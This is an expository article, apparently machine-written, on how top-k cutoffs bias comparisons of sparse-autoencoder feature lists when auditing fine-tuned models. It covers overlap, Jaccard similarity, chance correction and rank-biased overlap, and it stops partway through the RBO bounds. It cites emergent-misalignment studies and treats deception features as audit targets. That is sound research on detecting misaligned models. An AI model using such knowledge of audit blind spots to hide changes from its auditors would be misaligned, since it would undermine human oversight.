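# How top-k cutoffs on feature lists affect comparisons between models in interpretability audits

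## Feature lists in interpretability audits and how they are compared

An interpretability audit examines what happens inside an AI model, whereas an ordinary safety test examines only the model's answers. Many such audits compare two models. For example, an auditor might need to determine what changed when a developer fine-tuned a base model by training it further on a narrower set of data. For each model, the auditor has a list of the 20 internal features that respond most strongly to a set of test prompts. If 12 features appear on both lists, the auditor might report that the models are 60 percent alike and that the change lies in the other eight features on each list. That report could overstate or understate the change, because each list includes only the top 20 of thousands or millions of ranked features.

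Developers want these comparisons because human-written tests cover only the risks that somebody has already thought of. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) gives this limit as the reason for looking at differences between models. Programmers check a new version of a program by reading the lines that changed. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) describes the hope that auditors could review models the same way, which researchers call model diffing.

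### From activations to features

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it turns every token into a long list of numbers, the layer's activations. A single number in that list seldom has one meaning: it may rise for several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that rewrites the activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Its encoder takes the activation vector h and computes a value z for every feature, zero for most of them. Its decoder holds one direction v per feature and adds up the active ones:

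h ≈ z₁v₁ + z₂v₂ + … + zₘvₘ + b

Here m is the size of the dictionary, usually many times the length of h, and b is a constant. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to keep the error small with few features active. The features have no names until people or language models look at the texts that activate a feature most and write a label such as "sarcasm", as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) explain in their survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

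Early SAEs stayed sparse because the training objective penalised the sum of the feature values, but this penalty also shrank the values of features that were plainly present. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) replaced the penalty with TopK, a rule that keeps the k largest values on each input and sets all others to zero. They used it to train a dictionary of 16 million features on GPT-4.

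TopK gives every token the same number of features, regardless of how much information the token carries. In *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Leask and Nanda (2024) instead keep the B × k largest values across a batch of B inputs, so the number of features can vary between inputs. In their experiments, some inputs got a single feature and others more than 80. Whether a feature is kept then depends on the other inputs in the batch, which would be awkward in use, so after training they switch to a fixed threshold. They estimate it by averaging the smallest kept value over a number of batches.

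Under TopK, a feature can drop to zero on a token because other features grew, even if its own value before selection stayed the same. This matters to anyone who reads feature values off the encoder. For that reason, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring* (2025) trained its autoencoder with TopK, then replaced the rule with a shared threshold before using the features to monitor a model.

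In these audits, k can mean two different things. The k in a TopK autoencoder is the number of features the encoder can select on each token, and the designer fixes it before training. An auditor's cutoff k is the number of features the auditor keeps for comparison, and the auditor picks it afterwards. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) used an autoencoder with a k of 64 and a first cutoff of 1,000. The cutoff can be larger than the autoencoder's k because different tokens activate different features. With 64 features per token, at most 6,400 features can score above zero on a 100-token prompt. In a dictionary of two million, all the rest tie at zero.

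An ordinary SAE trains on one model. A crosscoder, which Lindsey and colleagues introduced, trains on two or more at once. Both models read the same text, and the encoder combines their activations into a single set of feature values. Separate decoders then rebuild each model's activations, so that every feature has one direction in the base model and another in the fine-tuned model. If a feature's direction has almost no length in one of them, the feature contributes nothing there and appears to belong to the other model alone. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, put this on a scale from 0 to 1:

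Δ = ½ · (1 + (‖v_chat‖ − ‖v_base‖) / max(‖v_chat‖, ‖v_base‖))

A value of 0 marks a feature found only in the base model, 1 a feature found only in the chat model, and 0.5 a feature whose directions are equally long in both. Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with a million features on Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model, and identified between four and five thousand features as specific to each model.

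### How an auditor makes a ranked list

Auditors build a feature list by choosing prompts, running the models on them, pooling each feature's activations over tokens, computing a ranking score, sorting the features by that score, and cutting off the list. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) did this in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, a study of models that turn broadly harmful after fine-tuning on narrow bad advice. They took 44 prompts that tend to draw out bad behaviour and ran them through two fine-tuned versions of the same model, one trained on subtly harmful advice and one on sound advice from the same field. They left out the tokens of the system prompt, the fixed instructions at the start of a conversation. They averaged each feature's activation over the tokens of each prompt and then over the 44 prompts, and subtracted the sound model's mean from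 the harmful model's. They sorted the features by this difference and kept the 200 with the largest increases and the 200 with the largest decreases. After reading the features' labels, they chose about 30 per model for further tests.

Each step has alternatives. Wang and colleagues averaged over all tokens of all prompts together, which gives long prompts more weight than averaging prompt by prompt. Taking the maximum over tokens instead of the mean changes the scores more. A feature that activates at 10 on one token out of 100 and at zero on the rest has the same mean as a feature that activates at 0.1 on every token, but its maximum is a hundred times higher. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) ignores activation strength and ranks features by the difference between two models in the share of texts where the feature is above zero on at least one token.

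When an auditor scores features by how much they differ between two models, the result is one list, ranked by change. There are two or more lists when the auditor ranks each model's features by their activations in that model, or ranks changes separately for each of several fine-tuned models. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned separately on medical, legal and security advice, and compared each harmful model with a sound one from the same field. They took the top 200 features for each field and gave priority to those that appeared in more than one list. This is a comparison of truncated lists, but the cutoff had only a mild effect, since a feature that just missed it in one field only lost some priority.

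Auditors shorten feature lists because nobody can read the whole ranking. Anthropic's researchers note on the Transformer Circuits Thread that even a short transcript can produce thousands to millions of feature activations, and that many features are "boring" because they track syntax or the particular wording of a model's decision. Similarly, most of the features that Vetter and colleagues classified by hand had nothing to do with alignment. Later stages also take more work per feature. Wang and colleagues narrowed 2.1 million features to 1,000, then to 40 and finally to 10, because they had to test each remaining feature in steering experiments, which add the feature's direction to the model's activations to see how its behaviour changes.

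AI agents that carry out audits face a similar limit on how much they can take in. In *AuditBench* (2026), an agent can call a tool that keeps the 50 strongest features at each token, and a language model then discards low-level features and positions whose features are incoherent. The limit of 50 is a cutoff, although it applies to each token separately, as an active budget does. Filters like these also change the candidate pool, the set of features that could have entered the list. If a feature passes the filters for one model but not the other, the lists differ for a reason unrelated to the feature's rank.

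### When two features count as the same

To count the features that two lists share, the auditor needs a rule for identity, and researchers use four.

The simplest way to compare two models' feature lists is to apply one dictionary to both models. Wang and colleagues trained an SAE on GPT-4o's activations over pre-training text, then ran the chat version of the model through it before and after fine-tuning. Feature 5,000 then has the same encoder and direction in both rankings, and both lists draw on the same pool of features. The method misses concepts that fine-tuning created, because a dictionary from the base model has no entry for them. Lindsey and colleagues describe it as showing how the new model uses abstractions that the old one already had. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to a panel of models, with one reusable set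 of feature coordinates and a separate signal for whatever falls outside it. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* uses the dictionary of a third model, which reads the two models' responses. The two models are again compared on the same features, but these describe the text the models wrote rather than their internal activations.

A crosscoder also gives both models a common dictionary, so their lists cover the same items. But its encoder computes one value per feature for both models together, so sorting by that value gives a single list. To get a list for each model, the auditor has to multiply each value by the length of the feature's direction in that model, which measures how much the feature contributes there. Even a shared feature may not mean the same thing in both models. Lindsey and colleagues found a few thousand shared features whose directions in the two models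 had low or even negative correlation. The training objective can also make a shared concept look exclusive to one model.

If each model comes with its own SAE, the auditor has to match features between the dictionaries. Feature directions are comparable only when both dictionaries describe the same space, such as one layer of one model. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) compares different models by running the same text through both and pairing each feature with the one in the other dictionary whose token-by-token activations correlate best with its own. This requires both models to split text into the same tokens. Several features can also end up with the same partner, and features with no real counterpart are still paired. The main results exclude many-to-one pairs, pairs that responded mainly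 to punctuation or padding, and pairs whose top tokens had no keyword in common.

An alternative is the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one assignment with the highest total similarity. *FaithfulSAE* (2025) then applies a threshold to sort the features into "shared" ones and "orphans". The choice of algorithm may matter little. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026), nearest-neighbour and one-to-one matching gave almost identical sets of matched features, with an overlap of 0.978 out of 1. That result is for dictionaries trained on similar activations, not for unrelated models. The choice of similarity measure matters more. In *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?*, Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues (2026) proved that two features can point in the same direction but never be active together, or point in perpendicular directions but have perfectly proportional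 activations. Matching by direction and matching by activation could therefore give opposite results for the same pair.

Matched dictionaries yield lists over the same items only if the pairing is one-to-one and the auditor drops unmatched features from both rankings before applying the top-k cutoff. Otherwise, an unmatched feature can take a place on one list that no feature on the other can match, which lowers the overlap. But dropping unmatched features can remove what the auditor is looking for, since that may be a feature that exists only in the fine-tuned model. Some unmatched features also reflect chance in training more than any difference between the models, because even two SAEs trained on the same model from different random initializations learn partly different features.

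Features from different models can be matched by their text labels without a shared space or shared tokens. *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (2026) converted written explanations of features into vectors that capture their meaning and searched these for concepts that different vision models share, though the results are described there as anecdotal. But labels are vague. *SAEExplainer* (2026) measured how often very different features had very similar descriptions among 2,000 features of Llama-3.1-8B. The rate was 15.92 percent for labels from Neuronpedia, a public library of feature explanations, and 3.74 percent for a newer method that writes more specific labels. Matching labels also doesn't make two lists cover the same items, because three features in one model may all match one feature labeled "legal language" in the other. The auditor can merge features under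 a fixed set of labels, but the ranking is then of topics rather than features.

### Agreement at depth d

Once the items are the same, the comparison is a matter of counting. Agreement at depth d is the share of the first d places filled by features that both lists contain up to that depth. If S(d) and T(d) are the sets of the first d features on the two lists, then

A(d) = |S(d) ∩ T(d)| / d

The two lists in the opening example share 12 of their 20 features, so A(20) = 0.6. A smaller example shows how A(k) changes with the cutoff k. Suppose the base model's top five features are, in order, refusal, politeness, medicine, arithmetic and law, and the fine-tuned model's are politeness, refusal, sarcasm, medicine and slang.

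| Depth d | Base model adds | Fine-tuned model adds | Features on both lists so far | A(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | refusal | politeness | none | 0/1 = 0 |
| 2 | politeness | refusal | refusal, politeness | 2/2 = 1 |
| 3 | medicine | sarcasm | refusal, politeness | 2/3 ≈ 0.67 |
| 4 | arithmetic | medicine | refusal, politeness, medicine | 3/4 = 0.75 |
| 5 | law | slang | refusal, politeness, medicine | 3/5 = 0.6 |

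Plotting these values against d gives the agreement curve, and a cutoff k picks out one point on it. An auditor who kept two features per model would find perfect agreement here, even though the two features have swapped places, because the measure ignores order within the first d. Medicine counts as a difference at depth 3 but as shared at depth 4. At depth 5, law counts as missing from the fine-tuned model's list, whether it narrowly missed fifth place or ranked last in the dictionary.

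## Mathematical analysis: how a fixed cutoff creates false agreement and disagreement

A cutoff treats a feature that just misses the list the same as the lowest-ranked feature, but this doesn't always distort the comparison. If an auditor wants to know which features are among the ten most active in both models, the overlap of the two top-ten lists is exactly the answer, apart from measurement noise. Agreement or disagreement is false only relative to a target, which is some other quantity the auditor wanted the overlap to represent.

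### Two measures and three targets

Overlap at k is the agreement A(k) at the depth where the lists end. If the lists share m features, it equals m/k. Many studies report Jaccard similarity instead, which divides the number of shared features by the number of distinct features on the two lists together:

J = m / (2k − m)

Two 20-feature lists that share 12 features have an overlap of 0.6 but a Jaccard similarity of 12/28, or 0.43. When all lists are the same length, both measures rank pairs of models in the same order, but they can rank averages over several pairs differently. For example, if a set contains one pair of identical lists and one pair with nothing in common, both measures average 0.5. If both pairs in another set have an overlap of 0.6, that set's average overlap is higher, at 0.6, but its average Jaccard similarity is lower, at 0.43.

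An auditor might use either number to estimate agreement over the whole ranking, meaning how closely the two models' orderings of all n features match. The target could also be the similarity of the scores themselves, or agreement on safety-relevant features, such as features for deception, wherever they rank. Two models can agree on one of these targets and differ on another. If every score in one model is the cube of the score in the other, the rankings are identical at every depth, but a feature that scores twice as high as its neighbour in one model scores eight times as high in the other. No choice of k would reveal that difference, because converting scores to ranks discards their sizes. Similarly, if a single deception feature climbs from place 4,000 to place 40, agreement over the whole ranking barely changes, even though this may be the one change the auditor was looking for.

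*Representation Redistribution in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compared two rules for selecting the features that respond when a prompt is altered in various ways. Response strength followed nearly the same pattern under both rules (rank correlation 0.986), but the selected sets had a Jaccard similarity of only 0.698. An auditor could therefore use either rule to find which alterations affect the model most, but the choice of rule matters when identifying the features responsible.

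*Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) compared circuits, the parts of a network that carry out a task, in models trained from different random seeds. Among models with 90 percent of their weights removed, the Jaccard similarity at a cutoff of ten was 0.381 for the circuits' structure and 0.953 for their routing heads, so the same models look mostly different or almost identical depending on which of the two is compared.

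### Near-ties at the cutoff create false disagreement

Ranking scores are estimates. An auditor who averages activations over one set of prompts would get slightly different averages from another set. Take two features whose true scores differ by a gap g, and suppose each measured score carries independent, normally distributed noise with standard deviation s. The difference between the two measured scores then has mean g and standard deviation s√2, since the variances add. The features appear in the wrong order when this difference falls below zero, which happens with probability

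P(flip) = Φ(−g / (s√2))

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than x. Zuk, Ein-Dor and Domany (2012), in *Ranking Under Uncertainty*, derive the same formula, stated as the probability of the correct order.

An audit compares two noisy rankings. If the two models have identical true scores and the auditor measures them independently, each ranking has some probability p of reversing the true order of a given pair of features. The rankings disagree about the pair when exactly one of them reverses it, which happens with probability 2p(1 − p).

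| Gap between true scores | One ranking has the wrong order | Two rankings disagree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| s | 24% | 36% |
| 2s | 8% | 14% |
| 3s | 2% | 3% |

More prompts reduce the noise, but slowly. If a feature's activation varies between prompts with standard deviation σ, its mean over N prompts has s = σ/√N. With 44 prompts, the number that Vetter and colleagues used, s is about 0.15σ, and halving it would take 176 prompts. Running both models on the same prompts increases the overlap between their lists, because an unusual prompt tends to raise or lower the same feature in both, so features change places in both rankings together. The shared order may still be wrong, because both lists depend on the same sample.

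Flips change the overlap only when they cross the cutoff. Suppose that k = 10 and that the features ranked 8 to 10 in the first model score 5.03, 5.02 and 5.01, while the next three score 5.00, 4.99 and 4.98. In the second model, the two groups' scores are swapped and all other scores are the same. The top-10 lists share seven features, so the overlap is 0.7 and the Jaccard similarity is 7/13, or 0.54. An auditor might report that the models share only about half their leading features, although just six scores differ, each by 0.03, or about 0.6 percent.

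The expected number of such mismatches depends on how crowded the scores are at the cutoff. Suppose r features fall within every stretch of length s near the cutoff, and the cutoff itself hardly moves. A feature whose true score lies x noise units above the cutoff makes the first list but misses the second with probability Φ(x)Φ(−x). Adding this up over all nearby features, on both sides of the cutoff, gives

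expected mismatches per list = r / √π ≈ 0.56r

With five features per stretch, two lists from models with identical true scores would each contain about three features that the other lacks. That is about 30 percent of the list at k = 10, but only 3 percent at k = 100 if the scores are equally crowded there. However, scores tend to bunch up further down a ranking, so r usually grows with k. If the scores follow an exponential distribution, r grows in proportion to k, and the expected share of mismatches is the same at every cutoff. Lengthening the list therefore does not reliably reduce the share of mismatches caused by boundary noise.

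A TopK autoencoder has a similar boundary at its active budget. *Sparse Autoencoder Attribution Graphs Are Decided at the Margin* (Li, 2026) found that the best unselected feature typically lies very close to this boundary. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often features near the boundary drop out when the text is paraphrased.

Noise also reduces agreement between whole rankings, but less sharply. Zuk and colleagues compared overlap at k with Kendall's τ, which they define as the share of all feature pairs that two rankings put in the same order. When the true scores and the noise are normally distributed with equal spread, τ between the true and measured rankings is 0.75, while the measured top tenth contains only about 47 percent of the true top tenth. Part of this gap comes from the different scales, since two unrelated rankings would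 have a τ of 0.5 but an overlap of 0.1. If both measures are rescaled so that chance is 0 and perfect agreement is 1, the values become 0.50 and 0.42, so the cutoff still makes the comparison more fragile, but by less than the difference between the raw values.

Medical researchers ran into this problem when they ranked thousands of genes by how well their activity predicts a cancer patient's survival. For six sets of patient data, Zuk and colleagues calculated how much of the true top one percent of genes a study would recover. The expected overlap reached about half only with around 1,000 patients, and the existing lists came from a few hundred patients or fewer. *Effects of sample size on robustness and prediction accuracy* drew random samples from a single set of 1,372 patients and compared the top 100 genes from each. Two samples of 100 patients shared 1.33 percent of their genes on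 average, and two samples of 600 shared 16.56 percent. All of the disagreement was false, since every sample came from the same population. The improvement with sample size is somewhat overstated, because two random samples of 600 from this set share about 44 percent of their patients.

Brain imaging studies allow a more direct comparison of results with and without a cutoff. Researchers compute a statistic for each small volume of the brain and usually show only the regions where it passes a threshold. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability in group‐level task‐fMRI results* ran the same scans through different combinations of software. In one case, the full maps from two analyses, before thresholding, had a correlation of 0.93, but their thresholded regions of negative activation did not overlap because one analysis found two such regions and the other found none. Taylor, Aggarwal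 and colleagues (2025), in *Go Figure*, discuss a larger project in which about 70 teams analysed the same data. The teams' thresholded maps overlapped little, although many of their full maps were strongly correlated. Taylor and colleagues also found that removing one participant from a group of around 47 cut the number of thresholded regions by 25 percent in one case and raised it by 18 percent in another.

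Low overlap can also come from real differences between results. *Isolating the sources of pipeline‐variability* also describes a change of software that brought the overlap below 0.35 and the correlation between the full maps below 0.75, so the maps differed even before thresholding. The analogy with feature lists is limited because these thresholds apply to the size of a statistic, so one map can be empty, while a top-k list always has k entries. If only three features respond clearly to an auditor's prompts, seven weak ones fill the remaining places in a top ten, and noise largely determines which seven.

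Near-duplicate features can lower the overlap further. A large dictionary may hold several features for almost the same concept, and if the two lists include different ones, a plain count treats them as unrelated. *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features* (2020) compared measures that credit such near-matches with one that doesn't, on all 16,384 possible pairs of subsets of seven features. The measures that credit near-matches produced very different assessments from the one that doesn't.

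### Generic features at the top create false agreement

Suppose two models have the same ten most active features, which track punctuation, sentence structure and the chat format. A feature for concealing information ranks 40th in one model and 4,000th in the other. The top-ten overlap is 100 percent, and would be even if that feature ranked last in the second model. The result is correct for the top ten but badly misleading as a measure of agreement on safety-relevant features.

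Two models can share all of their top k features and still disagree on most of the features ranked below them. At a greater depth d, they must share at least those k features, but they need not share any others if d is at most half the pool. The fraction of their top d features that they share can therefore be as low as k/d. For example, two models that share all of their top 10 features could have an agreement of only 0.1 at depth 100 and 0.01 at depth 1,000.

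False agreement of this kind is a particular risk when auditors rank by activation strength, because features that respond to almost any text will be strong in both models. Ranking by the change between the models removes features that are equally active in both, but it makes the order noisier. The difference between two independent scores has noise s√2 instead of s, so the order of two features flips with probability Φ(−g/2s). For a gap equal to s, that raises the risk from 24 to 31 percent. Using the same prompts for both models removes some of this added noise, since shared noise cancels in the subtraction.

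Taylor and colleagues illustrate false agreement with four brain maps, one real and three constructed. In the real map, the left and right sides of the brain respond similarly. The three constructed maps differ: in one the two sides respond in opposite ways, in another only the right side responds, and in the third the pattern looks like an artefact. A conventional threshold makes all four images identical because the same single region passes it in each map. Thresholds can therefore hide large differences, but this example doesn't show how often that happens, because three of the maps are constructed.

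### Agreement curves can cross

Suppose an auditor wants to know which of two fine-tuned models stayed closer to its base. The first base and fine-tuned pair, models A and B, share 2 of their top 10 features and 40 of their top 50. The second pair, models C and D, share 6 of their top 10 and 30 of their top 50.

| Pair | Overlap at 10 | Jaccard at 10 | Overlap at 50 | Jaccard at 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
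| A and B | 0.2 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 0.67 |
| C and D | 0.6 | 0.43 | 0.6 | 0.43 |

At a cutoff of 10, C and D are the more similar pair, but at 50, A and B are. If the shared features accumulate evenly between these two cutoffs, the agreement curves cross between 21 and 22. An auditor who reports a single cutoff unknowingly determines which pair appears more similar.

Both answers are valid. A and B use largely the same broad set of features but rank different ones highest, while C and D agree to the same degree at both depths. Which pair is closer depends on whether the target gives more weight to the top-ranked features or to the whole set.

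Reporting both cutoffs still doesn't show how far the missing features moved. Eight of A's top ten features are missing from B's top ten, and ten of A's top fifty are missing from B's top fifty. Those eight features could all rank below 50th in B, which would mean B hardly uses them, or they could all rank between 11th and 50th, which would mean fine-tuning only rearranged them. To tell these cases apart, the auditor has to look up each missing feature's rank in the other model.

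Changing the cutoff doesn't always reverse a comparison. *Comparison and evaluation of methods for generating differentially expressed gene lists* applied ten ranking methods to nine sets of gene data and grouped the methods by how much their lists overlapped. The groups were consistent for the top 50, 100 and 200 genes, even though only 21.6 percent of the top 100 genes appeared on all ten lists. These cutoffs span only a fourfold range, so the result doesn't rule out a reversal at 10. *A Similarity Measure for Indefinite Rankings* (Webber, Moffat and Zobel, 2010) introduced rank-biased overlap, which averages agreement over all depths instead of using a single cutoff.

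### How much overlap chance produces

Two lists can share features even if the models have nothing to do with each other. Fix the first list, and fill the second by drawing k features at random from a pool of n. Each feature drawn has a k/n chance of being on the first list, so the expected number shared is

k × k/n = k²/n

The overlap expected by chance, as a share of the list, is k/n. It rises with the cutoff and reaches 1 when k = n, because both lists then contain the whole pool. A cutoff that is too deep can therefore produce false agreement, as can one that is too shallow.

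Kuncheva (2007), in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*, proposed a correction. Her field was feature selection, in which a program chooses the input variables that best predict an outcome, such as the words that mark an email as spam. Repeated runs on slightly different data often choose different variables, and she wanted to measure how consistent the choices were. She asked for an index that rises with the number of shared features, has limits that do not depend on n or k, and has a constant value for lists drawn at random. Dividing the overlap beyond chance by the largest possible overlap beyond chance meets all three requirements:

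I = (m − k²/n) / (k − k²/n) = (mn − k²) / (k(n − k))

Kuncheva's index is 1 for identical lists and averages 0 for random ones. When she tested it on ten random orderings of the same features, it stayed near zero at every list length, but Jaccard similarity rose as the lists grew longer. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) describes these two as the most widely accepted measures for comparing top-k lists.

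If k = 50 and the lists share 20 features, the overlap is 0.4. The index depends on the pool:

| Pool size n | Shared by chance (k²/n) | Kuncheva's index |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.5 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 2.5 | 0.37 |
| 6,400 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| 65,536 | 0.04 | 0.40 |

Chance accounts for well over half of the shared features when the pool has 200 features, but for so few when it has 65,536 that the corrected index is practically equal to the raw overlap.

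The index measures how strong the agreement is, not whether luck could explain it. For n = 200, the number of features that two random lists share has a standard deviation of about 2.7, so an overlap of 20 is 2.8 standard deviations above the expected 12.5. Luck is very unlikely to explain that overlap, even though its index of 0.20 is low. For n = 65,536, two random lists would share two or more features less than once in a thousand tries. Almost any overlap is then better than chance, so we learn very little about how similar the models are from knowing that their overlap beats chance.

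When the overlap curves of two pairs of models cross, the correction doesn't determine which pair is more similar either, because for the same k and n the index ranks the pairs in the same order as raw overlap. It changes comparisons only between different cutoffs or pool sizes. With a pool of 200, for example, the constant overlap of 0.6 between C and D becomes 0.58 at a cutoff of 10 and 0.47 at a cutoff of 50, but the index for A and B still overtakes it at the same cutoff as before.

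In *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018) tested 15 stability measures against five requirements, including a correction for chance, and found that none met all five. Jaccard similarity failed only the chance requirement. Kuncheva's index failed because it is undefined for lists of different lengths, which an auditor gets by keeping every feature above a fixed score. Their replacement measure equals Kuncheva's index when the lists are the same length. For two lists of different lengths, it amounts to replacing k with the average length. They also derived confidence intervals, but these need many lists, such as those from repeated resampling of the data, so a single list from each of two models is not enough.

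### Which features belong in the pool

The formula for chance assumes that the auditor knows n. *An information measure for comparing top k lists* (2013) separates rankings with a known pool, such as the genes in an experiment, from rankings with an unknown one, such as the pages a search engine could have returned. A shared dictionary is a known pool, since its size is fixed. But that size is often the wrong n, because many of the dictionary's features could never have made the list.

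The pool should contain the features that were still eligible when the auditor applied the cutoff. If the auditor first discards features whose labels look irrelevant and 200 remain, n is 200, even if the dictionary has 65,536 entries. Features that never activate on the chosen prompts should not count either, as long as enough others activate to fill the list. In the earlier example of a 100-token prompt, that limits the pool to at most 6,400 features. Using the full dictionary size as n understates the agreement expected by chance, which makes the observed agreement look more impressive.

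The two models may also have different pools of eligible features. If n₁ features are eligible in one model, n₂ in the other, and c in both, then each common feature appears on both lists by chance with probability (k/n₁)(k/n₂), so the expected number shared is ck²/(n₁n₂). With 200 eligible features per model and 100 in common, two random lists of 50 would share 6.25 features on average, half as many as with identical pools.

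Even with the right n, k²/n can understate the overlap expected by chance, because it assumes that every eligible feature is equally likely to make the list. Features that respond to almost any text make nearly every list. If feature i makes a model's list with probability pᵢ, two unrelated models share on average the sum of all the pᵢ², which equals k²/n when the probabilities are equal and is larger otherwise. Suppose 25 generic features make every model's top 50, and the other 25 places are filled at random from the rest of a 65,536-feature dictionary. Two unrelated models would then share about 25 features and get an index of 0.5. If an audit found 20 shared features, for an index of 0.4, its models would agree less than unrelated models do on average, even though 20 is far more than the 0.04 shared features that k²/n gives as the chance level.

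A baseline measured on real models or dictionaries avoids the assumption of equal probabilities. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) used one to judge how many features of a new type of autoencoder had no close match in a standard one. It counted a feature as new if the inputs that activated it had a Jaccard similarity below 0.1 with those of every standard feature. By the same rule, 68 percent of the features in one standard autoencoder had no match in another that differed only in its random seed. A finding that 70 percent of a dictionary's features are new would therefore mean little, since changing the seed alone produces almost as many.

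## Mathematical analysis: similarity measures for incomplete rankings

Measuring only the overlap between two top-k lists ignores some of the information in them. Each list also gives the order of its features, and any feature missing from a list must rank below all k features on it. Researchers who compare search engines have built measures that use this information, because a search engine returns only the top of its ranking and two engines often return different pages. These measures reduce some of the distortions caused by a fixed cutoff, but researchers who use them must still make an assumption about how the omitted features are ranked.

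### Counting pairs in opposite order

Kendall's distance between two complete rankings is the number of pairs of items they put in opposite orders. It is 0 for identical rankings and n(n − 1)/2 for reversed rankings of n items. It can't be computed directly from two top-k lists that contain different features, because some ranks are missing. Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar adapted it to such lists in *Comparing Top k Lists* (2003). They considered plain overlap inadequate because it makes two top-ten lists in reverse order look almost the same.

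Their version assigns a penalty to every pair of items that appear on at least one list. The examples below use the two five-feature lists from earlier: refusal, politeness, medicine, arithmetic, law for the base model, and politeness, refusal, sarcasm, medicine, slang for the fine-tuned one.

| Where the pair appears | Penalty | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Both features on both lists | 0 for the same order, 1 for opposite orders | Refusal and politeness swap places: 1 |
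| Both on one list, only one on the other | 0 if the feature on both lists ranks ahead where both appear, otherwise 1 | Sarcasm is ahead of medicine in the fine-tuned model, but only medicine is on the base model's list: 1 |
| One feature on each list | 1 | Arithmetic and sarcasm: 1 |
| Both on one list, neither on the other | q | Arithmetic and law: q |

The order in the second model is unknown only in the last case. The base model ranks arithmetic above law, but the fine-tuned model's list includes neither. The auditor has to choose the penalty q (Fagin and colleagues call it p, which here stands for RBO's persistence). Setting q = 0 assumes that the hidden order agrees, and q = ½ treats both orders as equally likely. Fagin and colleagues proved that q = 0 gives the smallest Kendall distance, and q = ½ the average, over all the ways to extend each list with the features found only on the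 other.

In the example, the swap of refusal and politeness adds 1, sarcasm and medicine add 1, the four pairs with one feature on each list add 4, and the two hidden pairs add 2q. The distance is therefore 6 + 2q. Two five-feature lists with nothing in common have a distance of 25 + 20q, so the example's distance is 24 percent of that for q = 0 and 20 percent for q = ½.

This distance distinguishes between cases with the same overlap. Suppose two top-ten lists share seven features in the same order, giving an overlap of 0.7. If the three mismatches occupy places 8 to 10 on both lists, as they might when features near the cutoff have nearly equal scores, the distance with q = 0 is 9 out of a possible 100. If they occupy places 1 to 3, it is 51. Counting pairs therefore reduces the false disagreement that noise creates at the cutoff.

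But like overlap, the distance doesn't measure how far a missing feature has fallen. Another distance from Fagin and colleagues makes an explicit assumption about this by placing every missing feature at a chosen position ℓ, then adds up how many places each feature moves between the lists. With ℓ = 6, as if each missing feature had just missed the list, the example gives 10 out of a possible 30, or 0.33. With ℓ = 1,000 it gives 0.40, which is one minus the overlap. The larger ℓ is, the more the result depends on which features are missing and the less on the order of those that remain.

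Fagin and colleagues designed their measures for lists with an unknown pool, such as search results. As a result, their Kendall distance can violate the triangle inequality, the rule that a direct route is never longer than a detour. For the two-item lists (1, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 4), the distance is 1 from the first to the second and 2 from the second to the third, but 4 + 2q from the first to the third. An auditor who follows a model through several rounds of fine-tuning therefore can't add up the distances between successive versions to get an upper limit on the total change. However, the direct distance is never more than a constant multiple of that sum.

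An auditor who applies one dictionary to both models knows the full pool of features. An older distance by Critchlow, which Fagin and colleagues describe, uses a fixed pool and obeys the triangle inequality. However, each feature missing from one of the lists adds roughly n, the size of the pool, to this distance. With a dictionary of 65,536 features, these additions far outweigh differences in order, so the distance mostly reflects how many features are missing.

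### Rank-biased overlap

Fagin and colleagues also suggested cutting both lists at every depth up to k, measuring the overlap at each, and combining the results. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) extends this idea to unobserved depths. Webber and colleagues wanted a measure that could compare lists with different items, that gave high ranks more weight than low ones, and whose bounds could only tighten as more of the ranking became visible. They found no existing measure that met all three requirements. Agreement A(d) fails the last one because it can rise or fall with every added rank and sets no limit on later values.

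RBO is a weighted average of agreement over all depths:

RBO = (1 − p) · [A(1) + p·A(2) + p²·A(3) + …]

The persistence p lies between 0 and 1. The weights model a reader who compares two lists from the top and continues to the next rank with probability p each time. RBO is the average agreement at the depth where this reader stops. RBO is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for rankings with no items in common.

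Corsi and Urbano (2024), in *How do Ties Affect the Uncertainty in Rank-Biased Overlap?*, illustrate the calculation with two lists of six items, f a d c b g and a f d g c e, and p = 0.8. The agreement at the six depths is 0, 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5 and 5/6. Multiplying each value by its weight and adding the results gives 0.485:

0.2·0 + 0.16·1 + 0.128·1 + 0.102·0.75 + 0.082·0.8 + 0.066·0.833 ≈ 0.485

This partial sum is not yet an estimate of similarity, since it counts all deeper agreement as zero. The depths from 7 onwards carry a weight of 0.8⁶, or 0.262. There are three ways to fill them in:

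- **Lower bound.** No further item ever matches. The lists still share the five items already seen, so agreement declines slowly, to 5/7, 5/8 and so on. This adds 0.134, for a total of 0.619.
- **Upper bound.** Every item matches as early as possible. The first list continues with e and the second with b, the two items still without a partner, so agreement reaches 7/7 at depth 7 and stays at 1. This adds the full 0.262, for a total of 0.747.
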